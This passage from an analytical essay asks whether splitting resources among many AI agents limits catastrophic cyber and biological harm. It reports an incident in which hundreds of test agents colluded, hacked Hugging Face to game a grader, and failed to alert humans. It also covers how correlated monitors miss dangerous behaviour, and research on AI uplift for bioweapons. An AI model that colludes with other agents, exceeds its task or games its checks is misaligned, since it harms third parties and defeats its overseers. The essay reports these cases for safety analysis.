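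Cheap labour also changes who is worth attacking. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that an attacker who can cheaply try thousands of targets can profit even if most attempts fail. As an invented example, suppose a dental practice would pay a $3,000 ransom, but breaking in takes $10,000 of a skilled person's time, so the attack would lose money. If an AI agent can make each attempt for $10 and succeeds once in a hundred times, each success costs $1,000 on average, and such practices become profitable targets. This makes a world of many small agents more vulnerable, because some of them would have been safe only as long as they weren't worth an expert's time.

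An attacker with a small budget can sometimes use other people's compute, which increases the harm it can do. SiliconANGLE reports that one attacker used an exposed access code to rent powerful chips at a victim's expense, and that a suspected Chinese group ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into.

### One update, millions of machines

Breaking into organisations one at a time is a slow way to cause widespread damage, even if each break-in costs only $1,000. Tampering with widely shared software is much faster, because a single change can reach every organisation that uses it.

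In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid destructive code in an update to an accounting program popular in Ukraine. The code, later called NotPetya, spread between computers on its own, partly using a hacking tool that somebody had stolen from the NSA and published two months earlier. Within hours it had reached companies far outside Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. American prosecutors later charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks.

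The six officers behind NotPetya had state backing, which gave them more support than most small actors have. But they didn't have to attack each computer separately, because the malware spread mostly through the victims' own networks.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused an outage by sending its customers a faulty update to software that protects their computers. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

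An agent with the access needed to send that update could have caused the same crash with almost no compute or money of its own. The criminal group TeamPCP has been attacking similar channels for distributing software since March 2026, according to SecurityWeek. It has tampered with software on several public sites where programmers around the world download components for their own programs. It has also published some of its tools, so others can copy its methods.

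Both events were still tiny compared with global harm. NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was about 1/8,000 of world output in 2017. Bostrom's economic threshold is a halving of world output for ten years. To reach it, an attacker would have to destroy about $400 trillion of production at 2017 levels, 40,000 times NotPetya's damage. The CrowdStrike estimate covers only part of the world, but even a total ten times higher would be about 1/2,000 of a year's world output. Neither event is known to have killed people in large numbers.

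A deliberate attack through a channel like CrowdStrike's could be much worse, since it could erase data instead of crashing machines. But even an attack a hundred times as costly as NotPetya would cause only 1/400 of the damage needed to reach the economic threshold.

The main reason for the shortfall is that people can repair computers. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days. It was lucky that a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one machine before the attack, because that machine held the only surviving copy of some essential network data. Without that copy, rebuilding would have taken longer, but Maersk would still have had its ships, ports and crews. An attack on software usually leaves factories, farms and people intact, so work can resume once the computers are repaired.

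Attacks that damage physical equipment could cause longer disruption. Large electrical transformers, for example, can take years to replace, and a long power cut across a continent could kill a great many people by disrupting water, food and medical care. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage are a poor guide to how bad that could get, so it would be wrong to treat them as an upper limit on the harm a cyberattack could do.

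### Who gains more from AI?

Attackers' growing abilities would matter less if defenders improved just as quickly. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that they can at present. Chismon argues that an AI agent works best when it can tell whether it has succeeded. An attacker's agent usually can, because it either gets into the system or doesn't. A defender's agent often can't, because a week without incident may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked.

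Defenders also lose more from mistakes, because a failed defence can shut down the system it was meant to protect, while a failed attack may do the attacker almost no harm. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down. The CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers, for example, was part of a defence.

Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, is more hopeful. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more of the chips that run AI, and control the software, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants and AI adds little to that ability. Defenders are already losing, which gives them strong reasons to adopt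 AI quickly.

Saxe's argument about chips depends on the share of chips that defenders hold, and it works best where defenders pool their findings. A company's spare chips help a small hospital only if the company uses them to fix software that the hospital also runs, and the hospital installs the fix. Saxe lists weaknesses that an organisation often has to deal with itself, such as out-of-date software and accounts with too many permissions. More compute could help find them, but somebody at each organisation still has to fix them.

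If skilled teams could already break into anything, as he says, the absence of a catastrophe so far suggests that breaking in isn't enough to cause one. But until recently these teams were rare. AI may do little to increase the most harm the best attackers can do, but it may give many more people something like their abilities. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Computer Weekly that there was a lot of hype in the past about coming catastrophes, but that his greatest worry now is that powerful tools are reaching new actors.

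The figures from 2026 are mixed. In September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This could mean that defenders were fixing flaws faster than attackers could use them. In November, however, Google published a count that, as Greg Otto reports, found attackers had used 22 zero-days in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

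One month doesn't establish a trend, and an increase may partly reflect better detection. Still, if attackers' use of zero-days were random and independent, with an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen only about once in 400 months. Such months should be more common than that because one campaign may use several flaws. The count still weakens the claim that attacks hadn't risen, but it doesn't show whether they did more damage.

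The record number of patches is also hard to interpret. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later, once few flaws remain. A surge of fixes could mean that defenders are approaching the later stage, or only that AI has revealed how many flaws there are. Fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix contains clues to the flaw it repairs. The automated system that Google found in November studied fixes as they came out, which put the organisations slowest to install them most at risk.

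The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are known for arguing that AI will change society gradually, as other technologies have. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say it is plausible, but not yet certain, that AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defence in computer security. They think the evidence is strong enough to justify urgent action, and they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in this area. Their concern carries more weight because it runs against their general view.

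Chismon and Saxe may disagree less than they appear to. Chismon describes what defenders can safely automate now, and he expects the problem to take time and research to solve. Saxe describes advantages that defenders could use if they organised themselves well. For the next year or two, Chismon's account seems the better guide for small organisations, which have little staff time to supervise AI or repair its mistakes, and Saxe's for large software companies, which can test a fix before it reaches live systems.

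### What a small share still limits

Limiting an actor to a small share of the world's resources now does very little to prevent theft, extortion or the disruption of individual organisations. One person with a commercial AI agent attacked 17 organisations in a month, and the cost of another attempt is falling. Dividing compute into smaller shares wouldn't prevent such attacks unless each agent had too little to run a capable model, and even then an agent might steal more compute.

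Disruption on the scale of NotPetya or the CrowdStrike outage is harder to cause. An attacker needs access to something that millions of machines trust, or knowledge of a flaw that millions of machines share. Size isn't the main obstacle here either, since a company with a thousandth of the world's compute may have access that a company with a tenth of it lacks.

Global harm through computers alone still seems out of reach for a small actor, but also for most large ones. NotPetya's makers had a state behind them, yet the damage they caused was tens of thousands of times too small to count as global harm. Fragmentation explains little of that shortfall, since the damage was limited mainly by how quickly people could repair it.

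An attacker who wanted to keep the world economy down for ten years would have to keep breaking systems faster than everybody else could repair them, while being hunted. A small actor would be at a disadvantage, provided that the defenders helped one another. An attacker who used computers to do lasting physical damage in a single blow would not have to sustain such an effort.

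## Could one small actor cause a pandemic or a similar physical catastrophe?

An attacker could do lasting damage across the world by releasing a contagious disease once. Malware can also spread by itself, but people can wipe a computer and reinstall its software. Amodei worries more about biological attacks than cyberattacks because he thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and he is more hopeful that defenders can keep up with them.

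### A weapon that makes more of itself

Suppose one person catches a new disease, everyone who has it infects two more people, and each round of infection takes five days. If nothing slowed it, the thirtieth round, 150 days later, would bring more than a billion new cases. An attacker who infected ten people at the start would reach that point only about seventeen days sooner. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but the size of the first release still matters far less than how well the disease spreads.

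Amodei points out that a pathogen spreads unaided, while defenders must organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. Scientists developed the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year, a record, but by then the disease had killed well over a million people.

Even so, a pandemic can be terrible and still fall far short of global harm. Covid-19 has probably killed between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of the world's population, and the influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 1 to 5 per cent. A disease would have to kill 15 per cent of humanity to reach Bostrom's threshold, or 30 per cent of those infected if it infected half the world. The economic threshold is just as distant, since world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and recovered the following year. The threshold cost is therefore the cost of starting a pandemic several times deadlier than any in modern times,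 and starting a less deadly one may cost much less. Most of the evidence on AI concerns only some of the steps towards starting a pandemic of any size.

### From the screen to the laboratory

AI models reached expert level on written tests first. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. By the middle of that year, according to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons.

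A ratio like that doesn't show how likely success is. Tripling a beginner's chance could mean raising it from one in a million to three in a million, or from one in ten to three in ten. Nobody can measure the underlying chance directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a study of AI assistance with real weapons could break national security laws or international treaties, and that publishing the results could help attackers. Researchers therefore tend to use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

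Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could use AI models to solve difficult biology problems. They recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with a technical background who could program. The participants worked at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest problems, with either several AI models or only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often scored higher still on their own, so the beginners weren't getting the most out of them.

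That trial didn't test hands-on skills such as keeping cells alive or handling a pipette. The best evidence on those comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. Earlier public studies of hands-on work were rare and had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus that isn't known to cause disease. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use leading models with the safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet.

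Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on less demanding measures. At growing human cells, 69 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and those with AI tended to succeed about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

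Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Still, it suggests that mid-2025 models had a modest effect on beginners, and that a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks didn't lead to an equally large gain in the lab.

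In some ways, the trial was much easier than carrying out an attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, did each stage as a separate exercise, and had no reason to hide what they were doing. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home, while somebody planning an attack might take years.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

A common explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the explanation, because a video can show techniques that are hard to describe in text.

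In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found another cause. One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) succeeded at the practical step. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical step could have been as high as 41 per cent. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

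A repeat of the trial with newer models might therefore find a larger benefit. It is hard to say how much larger, because the people who chose the wrong DNA may also have been clumsier in the laboratory, in which case better advice would have helped them less.

Almost everybody had expected the beginners to do better. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows the median predictions for the proportion who would complete the core tasks, and the proportion the trial's designers had assumed.

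| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, even though they know the work best. Seventeen people are a small sample, but skilled people often forget how hard something was to learn. That is a reason for caution when experts say a beginner could manage a dangerous procedure.

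Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent before the forecasters saw the results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. Asked to suppose that a future trial found AI raised the success rate fivefold, they put the chance at 0.7 per cent. These figures include laboratory accidents, so the chance of a deliberate attack must be lower. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would also have to be 12,000 times larger to count as global harm. The middle half of the forecasters' initial answers ranged from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, so the median shouldn't carry much weight.

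### What AI does for people who already have skills

Experts who use AI may be a greater concern than beginners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly gives new abilities to people with little knowledge or makes experts more efficient. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which many participants in the laboratory trial couldn't do.

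When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it ran trials in which 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The graders still considered none of the plans fully workable, and the trials involved no laboratory work.

Developers' judgements about the dangers of their own models have become firmer over the past year or so. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards as a precaution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI and Anthropic did so without definitive evidence that the models were dangerous enough to need them. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty,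 that the model couldn't replace the rare experts whose talent is the main limit on inventing new weapons. Anthropic had called that second judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5, released three months earlier, than for previous models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had good resources.

These are a company's assessments of its own products. Admitting to a higher risk costs Anthropic money, but it also advertises how capable the models are. Amodei says the company's biological filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. Outsiders can do little to check the assessments because developers, with good reason, withhold many of the details.

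The resources needed to reach the threshold depend heavily on whether a known weapon would be enough or a new one is required. Some known diseases are very deadly and others spread very easily, but few do both, and doctors have vaccines or treatments for several of the worst. Killing 15 per cent of humanity would therefore probably take a new weapon, though this is not certain. If so, AI has so far made smaller catastrophes easier to cause, but one on that scale still depends on people with rare skills.

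*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Much of the same research can serve medicine, so the cases don't prove that anyone meant harm. But they show that the trials with beginners leave out an important group, trained scientists.

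For now, a lack of permission is often what keeps most users from the strongest biological help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Open-weight models can't be restricted this way, because their users can remove the safeguards. Specialised biological tools are even less protected. A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards of any kind on only 3 per cent of 375 such tools.

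Safeguards also depend on people making good decisions about them. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, considers how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major cyber, chemical or biological attack. It presents two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions. Such predictions are useful because it has been hard to say what evidence would refute the vulnerable world hypothesis. But a first major terrorist attack with AI could still be thousands of times smaller than a global catastrophe, so even if all nine predictions came true, we would learn more about whether people attempt such attacks than about how much harm one attacker could do.

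### What a rich cult couldn't do

Besides plans and advice, an attacker needs equipment, materials, practical skill, secrecy and enough patience to continue for months. AI can add more risk by helping a little with every obstacle than by removing one completely. If there are five such obstacles and a determined person has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each, the chance of getting past all five is about 3 per cent. Removing one obstacle would only double that, to 6 per cent. Raising the chance at every obstacle from 50 to 70 per cent would increase the total more than fivefold, to 17 per cent.

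However, the laboratory trial gives little sign that such gains accumulate across tasks. In Hong and colleagues' model, the benefit for the three core tasks was about 1.3-fold, no more than for one typical task. AI also did nothing for the obstacles the trial left out, such as finding a laboratory.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor safeguard. They say people lump together practical skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it, but diagnosing an undocumented failure in a procedure takes years of experience. Basic competence is common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022.

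That seems right about the basic techniques, although only one in seventeen of the trial's participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks. It also means that the skill that remains scarce is judgement about unfamiliar failures, and troubleshooting is among the tasks AI models do best in written tests.

The best-known real case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that wanted to cause mass slaughter. In the early 1990s it had roughly 10,000 members in Japan and more abroad, several trained scientists, and assets estimated at between hundreds of millions and a billion dollars. It worked on biological weapons for years and tried several times to use them, but as far as anyone knows, it killed nobody with them. It then turned to chemical weapons, and in 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds more, according to Amodei.

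Global harm at that time would have taken about sixty million times as many deaths. Aum had the motive, the patience and the money, and it controlled its own buildings and workers, but it lacked competence. It had to work in secret, so it couldn't easily ask outside specialists what it was doing wrong, and few members could tell the leader that a project was failing.

Aum's history can support either side. The group had far more money than most small actors and still failed completely at biology, which suggests that the threshold cost was very high. But what it lacked was knowledge, which AI models supply. A capable model without safeguards could have given Aum expert criticism with no risk that an outside adviser would go to the police. Aum is also only one group, and nobody knows how typical its blunders were. A competent group might have learned from its failures.

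Unlike a pathogen, sarin also doesn't multiply. Aum would have needed more gas or a better way of spreading it to harm ten times as many people, so its resources limited the harm even after it had a working weapon. Dividing resources does help against weapons that don't multiply.

### An attacker without hands

Some of these obstacles are smaller if the attacker is an AI agent, because an agent can't catch the disease it releases and doesn't get bored. But it can't do the physical lab work itself, so it needs people, robots or a laboratory that somebody else has automated.

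The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that people remain essential for overseeing and carrying out biological work, though partial automation may spread skills that used to be hard to get. The 2026 edition says that agents can now run specialised biological software and some laboratory equipment. The owners of this software and equipment can still decide what an agent may do with it.

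An agent with a budget could hire people. In a sense, Hong and colleagues tested a weak version of this, in which AI supplied the knowledge and beginners did the physical work. But the beginners were in charge and asked for help when they thought they needed it. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone than with a beginner, so an agent that directed the work might get more from its helpers than Hong's 77 beginners got from their models. The agent could also look for skilled workers, who make fewer mistakes but are more likely to recognise what they are making.

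Every person who helps an AI agent can refuse, bungle the work or report it. This provides real protection today, and it depends little on how much compute the agent holds. An agent with a tenth of the world's chips would face the same problem, although it could pay more people and survive more failures. The protection will weaken if laboratories need fewer staff. An agent would then mainly need permission to use a laboratory, and the owners would have to decide whether to trust it.

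A person who wants to do harm can do the physical work that an AI agent can't easily do itself. For the next few years, such a person with an agent's help is probably more dangerous than an agent working alone.

### Mirror life and the extinction study

Some biological threats are ones nobody can create yet. Many of the molecules in living things have two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. Amodei recounts that in 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against creating "mirror life", organisms built from the opposite forms. The enzymes that break down living material might not work on mirror bacteria, so the bacteria could spread uncontrollably and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth.

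The scientists thought it plausible that someone could create mirror bacteria within "one to few decades", though both the difficulty and the effects are very uncertain. No small actor could do this now, because it would first take a large research effort. Amodei worries that an AI far more capable than any in early 2026 might shorten that work and help someone finish it. The cost might also fall abruptly after the first team had done all the research, because the bacteria would reproduce and anyone who obtained a sample would avoid most of the expense.

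A team at RAND asked in 2025 whether AI could cause human extinction by nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, explains in Scientific American that they defined extinction as the death of every person, and asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. They concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. Vermeer considers pandemics a bigger threat than the other two, ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports.

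Extinction is a much higher bar than Bostrom's threshold for global harm. A disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about eighty million people alive, so RAND would not count it as extinction, even though it would exceed Bostrom's threshold more than six times over. The RAND study is therefore reassuring about extinction but provides little evidence about whether somebody could kill one person in seven.

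The three routes also differ in how much an attacker would have to control. Changing the climate enough to starve a large part of humanity would take years of industrial production on an enormous scale. An agent with a small share couldn't do it, and everyone else would see it happening and have plenty of time to intervene. Nuclear war could plausibly kill more than a billion people, mostly through famine, but an attacker would need to build an arsenal or get control of a state's guarded one. Only disease could let a small quantity of material do worldwide harm without the attacker first taking over someone else's weapons.

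### Where the threshold cost seems to lie

With the AI models of mid-2025, a beginner working alone was almost certainly far from being able to cause a pandemic. Most study participants couldn't complete the core tasks even with a harmless virus and a laboratory they didn't have to pay for. Some well-funded groups of trained people may already be able to start a serious outbreak, and Anthropic's assessments suggest that AI is making this easier. Causing global harm probably still takes rare expertise that neither money nor current models can fully replace.

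If that expertise stopped being scarce, money might not be much of a barrier. Suppose causing global harm cost $1 billion, the top of the estimates for Aum's wealth. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so if one year's output were divided equally, every agent would have less than $1 billion only if there were more than 110,000 agents. If the price were $10 million, there would have to be more than eleven million. Both prices are invented, and probably nobody outside a few secret programmes has a good estimate, but they illustrate how finely the world would have to divide its resources if lack of money were its only protection.

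Reasonable estimates vary very widely. The largest laboratory trial tested people with almost no training, using models that are now more than a year old. The trials with experts went no further than written plans. A laboratory trial that gave 2026 models to trained biologists would reduce the uncertainty more than any further test of beginners at a computer, but no such trial seems to have been published.

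## Do limits on separate agents add up to a limit on the whole?

Suppose an act of global harm cost $1 billion, and no agent had more than $200 million. Five agents with $200 million each could still pay for it together.

The threshold model gives a similar result. In year 0, each of the hundred agents holds 10 units and the act requires 50, so five agents together are enough. In year 1, each holds 20 and the act requires only 25, so two are enough. By year 2, any agent can do it alone. In the first two years, the limit on each agent protects the world only if the agents can't or won't combine their units.

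Dividing resources among more agents makes it harder for them to combine. If a thousand agents had split the resources of year 0, each would have held 1 unit, and the act would have required fifty of them. Large conspiracies are hard to keep secret. If each recruit had a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plan, a group of four recruits would all keep quiet about 66 per cent of the time, but a group of forty-nine would do so only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

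However, adding up holdings can understate what a pool of agents could do, because its members may hold different things, such as money, an account with a powerful model, or permission to use a laboratory. Sharing findings also helps attackers in the same way it helps defenders search software for flaws.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest evidence on whether AI agents will pool their resources comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and budget, and meant to keep them separate.

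Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents made contact and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the group got into the company's systems and obtained private records.

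No human had told them to do this. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automated grader to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this grader. OpenAI wasn't using a grader that made such a check, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

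Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the others could use what they learned. An agent working alone would gain nothing from an experiment that ended its own run. Agents whose budgets were running out also passed their notes to agents that had more left. The project could therefore continue after any one agent's budget ran out, which is a serious problem for any limit that relies on small budgets.

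The incident also counts against the idea that many AIs will stop the occasional bad one. At the height of the attack, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the shared message board joined in. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part and between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to. The 10 per cent chance of reporting in the earlier example would have been much too high an estimate for these agents.

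OpenAI didn't notice either, and discovered its agents' role only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

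But the group's coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. One agent accidentally impersonated another, and one gave the others about forty seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. By early on 12 July, the attack had produced little that helped with the grader. A large number of runs then ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. A pool that depends on a few coordinators may be easier to break up than its size suggests.

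The agents were also unusually likely to cooperate. They all belonged to OpenAI, and about 95 per cent were copies of a single internal model, while the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were taking the same test, so they had the same goal, and a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. Agents working for rival companies would have less reason to help one another. The incident is strong evidence that separate compartments may not keep agents apart, but much weaker evidence that agents with different owners would cooperate.

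The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, which made mistakes that took time to catch.

Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, according to *the hugging face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found it useful to communicate. If that is right, agents may work together whenever a task is easier with help, even without any hostility towards people.

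### The same mistake a thousand times

Agents can also go wrong together without communicating. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several firms use agents built on similar models and overlapping data, the agents may settle on the same strategies without collaborating. People can also act alike without planning to, as in a bank run, so the paper goes too far when it describes correlated behaviour among humans as always intentional. But AI agents could be much more alike than a bank's customers.

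Shared mistakes matter for fragmentation because a divided world relies on many agents to watch one another. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out how much extra monitors help if their errors are correlated. The two authors are on the staff of the US Federal Reserve system. Suppose that N monitors measure the same thing, that each one's error has variance s² (a measure of how far it typically strays from the truth), and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The average of their readings then has variance

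s² × ((1 − r)/N + r)

The first part comes from errors peculiar to each monitor, which tend to cancel out as N grows, and the second from errors the monitors share, which don't cancel out however many are added. A hundred independent monitors reduce the variance to 0.01 s². If r is 0.5, a hundred monitors reduce it only to 0.505 s², about as good as two independent ones, and ten thousand reduce it to 0.50005 s².

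A set of monitors can completely miss a dangerous change in an agent's behavior. Nagaraj and Lee imagine monitors that count a programming agent's destructive operations but don't record what it destroys. If the agent switched from deleting scratch work to deleting the main version of a program at the same rate, none of the monitors would detect the change, and adding more of the same kind wouldn't help.

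The numbers in their paper are illustrative, but other researchers have measured how alike models' errors are. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39. The panel carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

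Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and examined the behaviour that the gap between a share's price and its true value didn't explain. They estimate that averaging over any number of models could reduce the variance of this unexplained behaviour only from 0.021 to 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models.

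The highest figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The table applies the formula to each result, but the rows aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and methods differ.

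| Whose errors | Correlation | Independent judges that 100 would equal |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 to 9 |
| Models as judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Models as traders (Ross and colleagues) | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Models as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Groups of people have this problem too, since a hundred human forecasters are worth only a handful of independent ones. But on these figures, groups of AI models benefit even less from their size.

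Similar behaviour among agents can be useful when it's right. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with AI agents in a simulated market, the price stayed closer to the share's true value. Then they gave every agent the same false commentary, claiming that the share was worth 25 to 30 per cent less than it seemed. With only AI agents trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. If agents are similar, someone who can mislead one may be able to mislead most of them.

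A shared fault may also be easier to repair. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in settings where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by changing the instructions it gave during training. If thousands of agents run on one base model, its developer may be able to correct them all with one update, whereas agents running on different models might need a separate repair for each model. This advantage depends on finding the fault before it causes irreversible harm.

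### Many attempts

Harm can also accumulate when agents act alone and fail independently. In the ratio contest, division makes attackers weaker but more numerous. Suppose each of N equal agents attacks once, in turn, while all the others defend, and all agents return to full strength between attacks. If t (the attacker's advantage) and m (how much superior resources count) are both 1, the expected number of successes is 1 regardless of N, and the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent with ten agents and 63 per cent with a hundred. If m is 2 instead, the expected number falls from about 0.12 with ten agents to 0.01 with a hundred.

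Even in that case, small chances add up if the agents keep trying. Ten agents would need about six rounds before it was more likely than not that one attack had succeeded, and a hundred agents would need about 68. If a round took a year, the extra division would delay that point by around sixty years. With weekly rounds, the hundred agents would reach it in about sixteen months. AI agents don't get tired, and some may not fear punishment, so the rounds could be short.

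These figures probably overstate the risk from repeated attacks, because real defenders would learn from each attempt and try to strip the attacker of the resources it needs to attack again. Success in this model also means only that the attacker beat the others, which might fall far short of global harm. But a limit that makes each attempt unlikely to succeed protects much less if agents lose little by failing and nobody removes those that fail.

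### Harm that nobody intends

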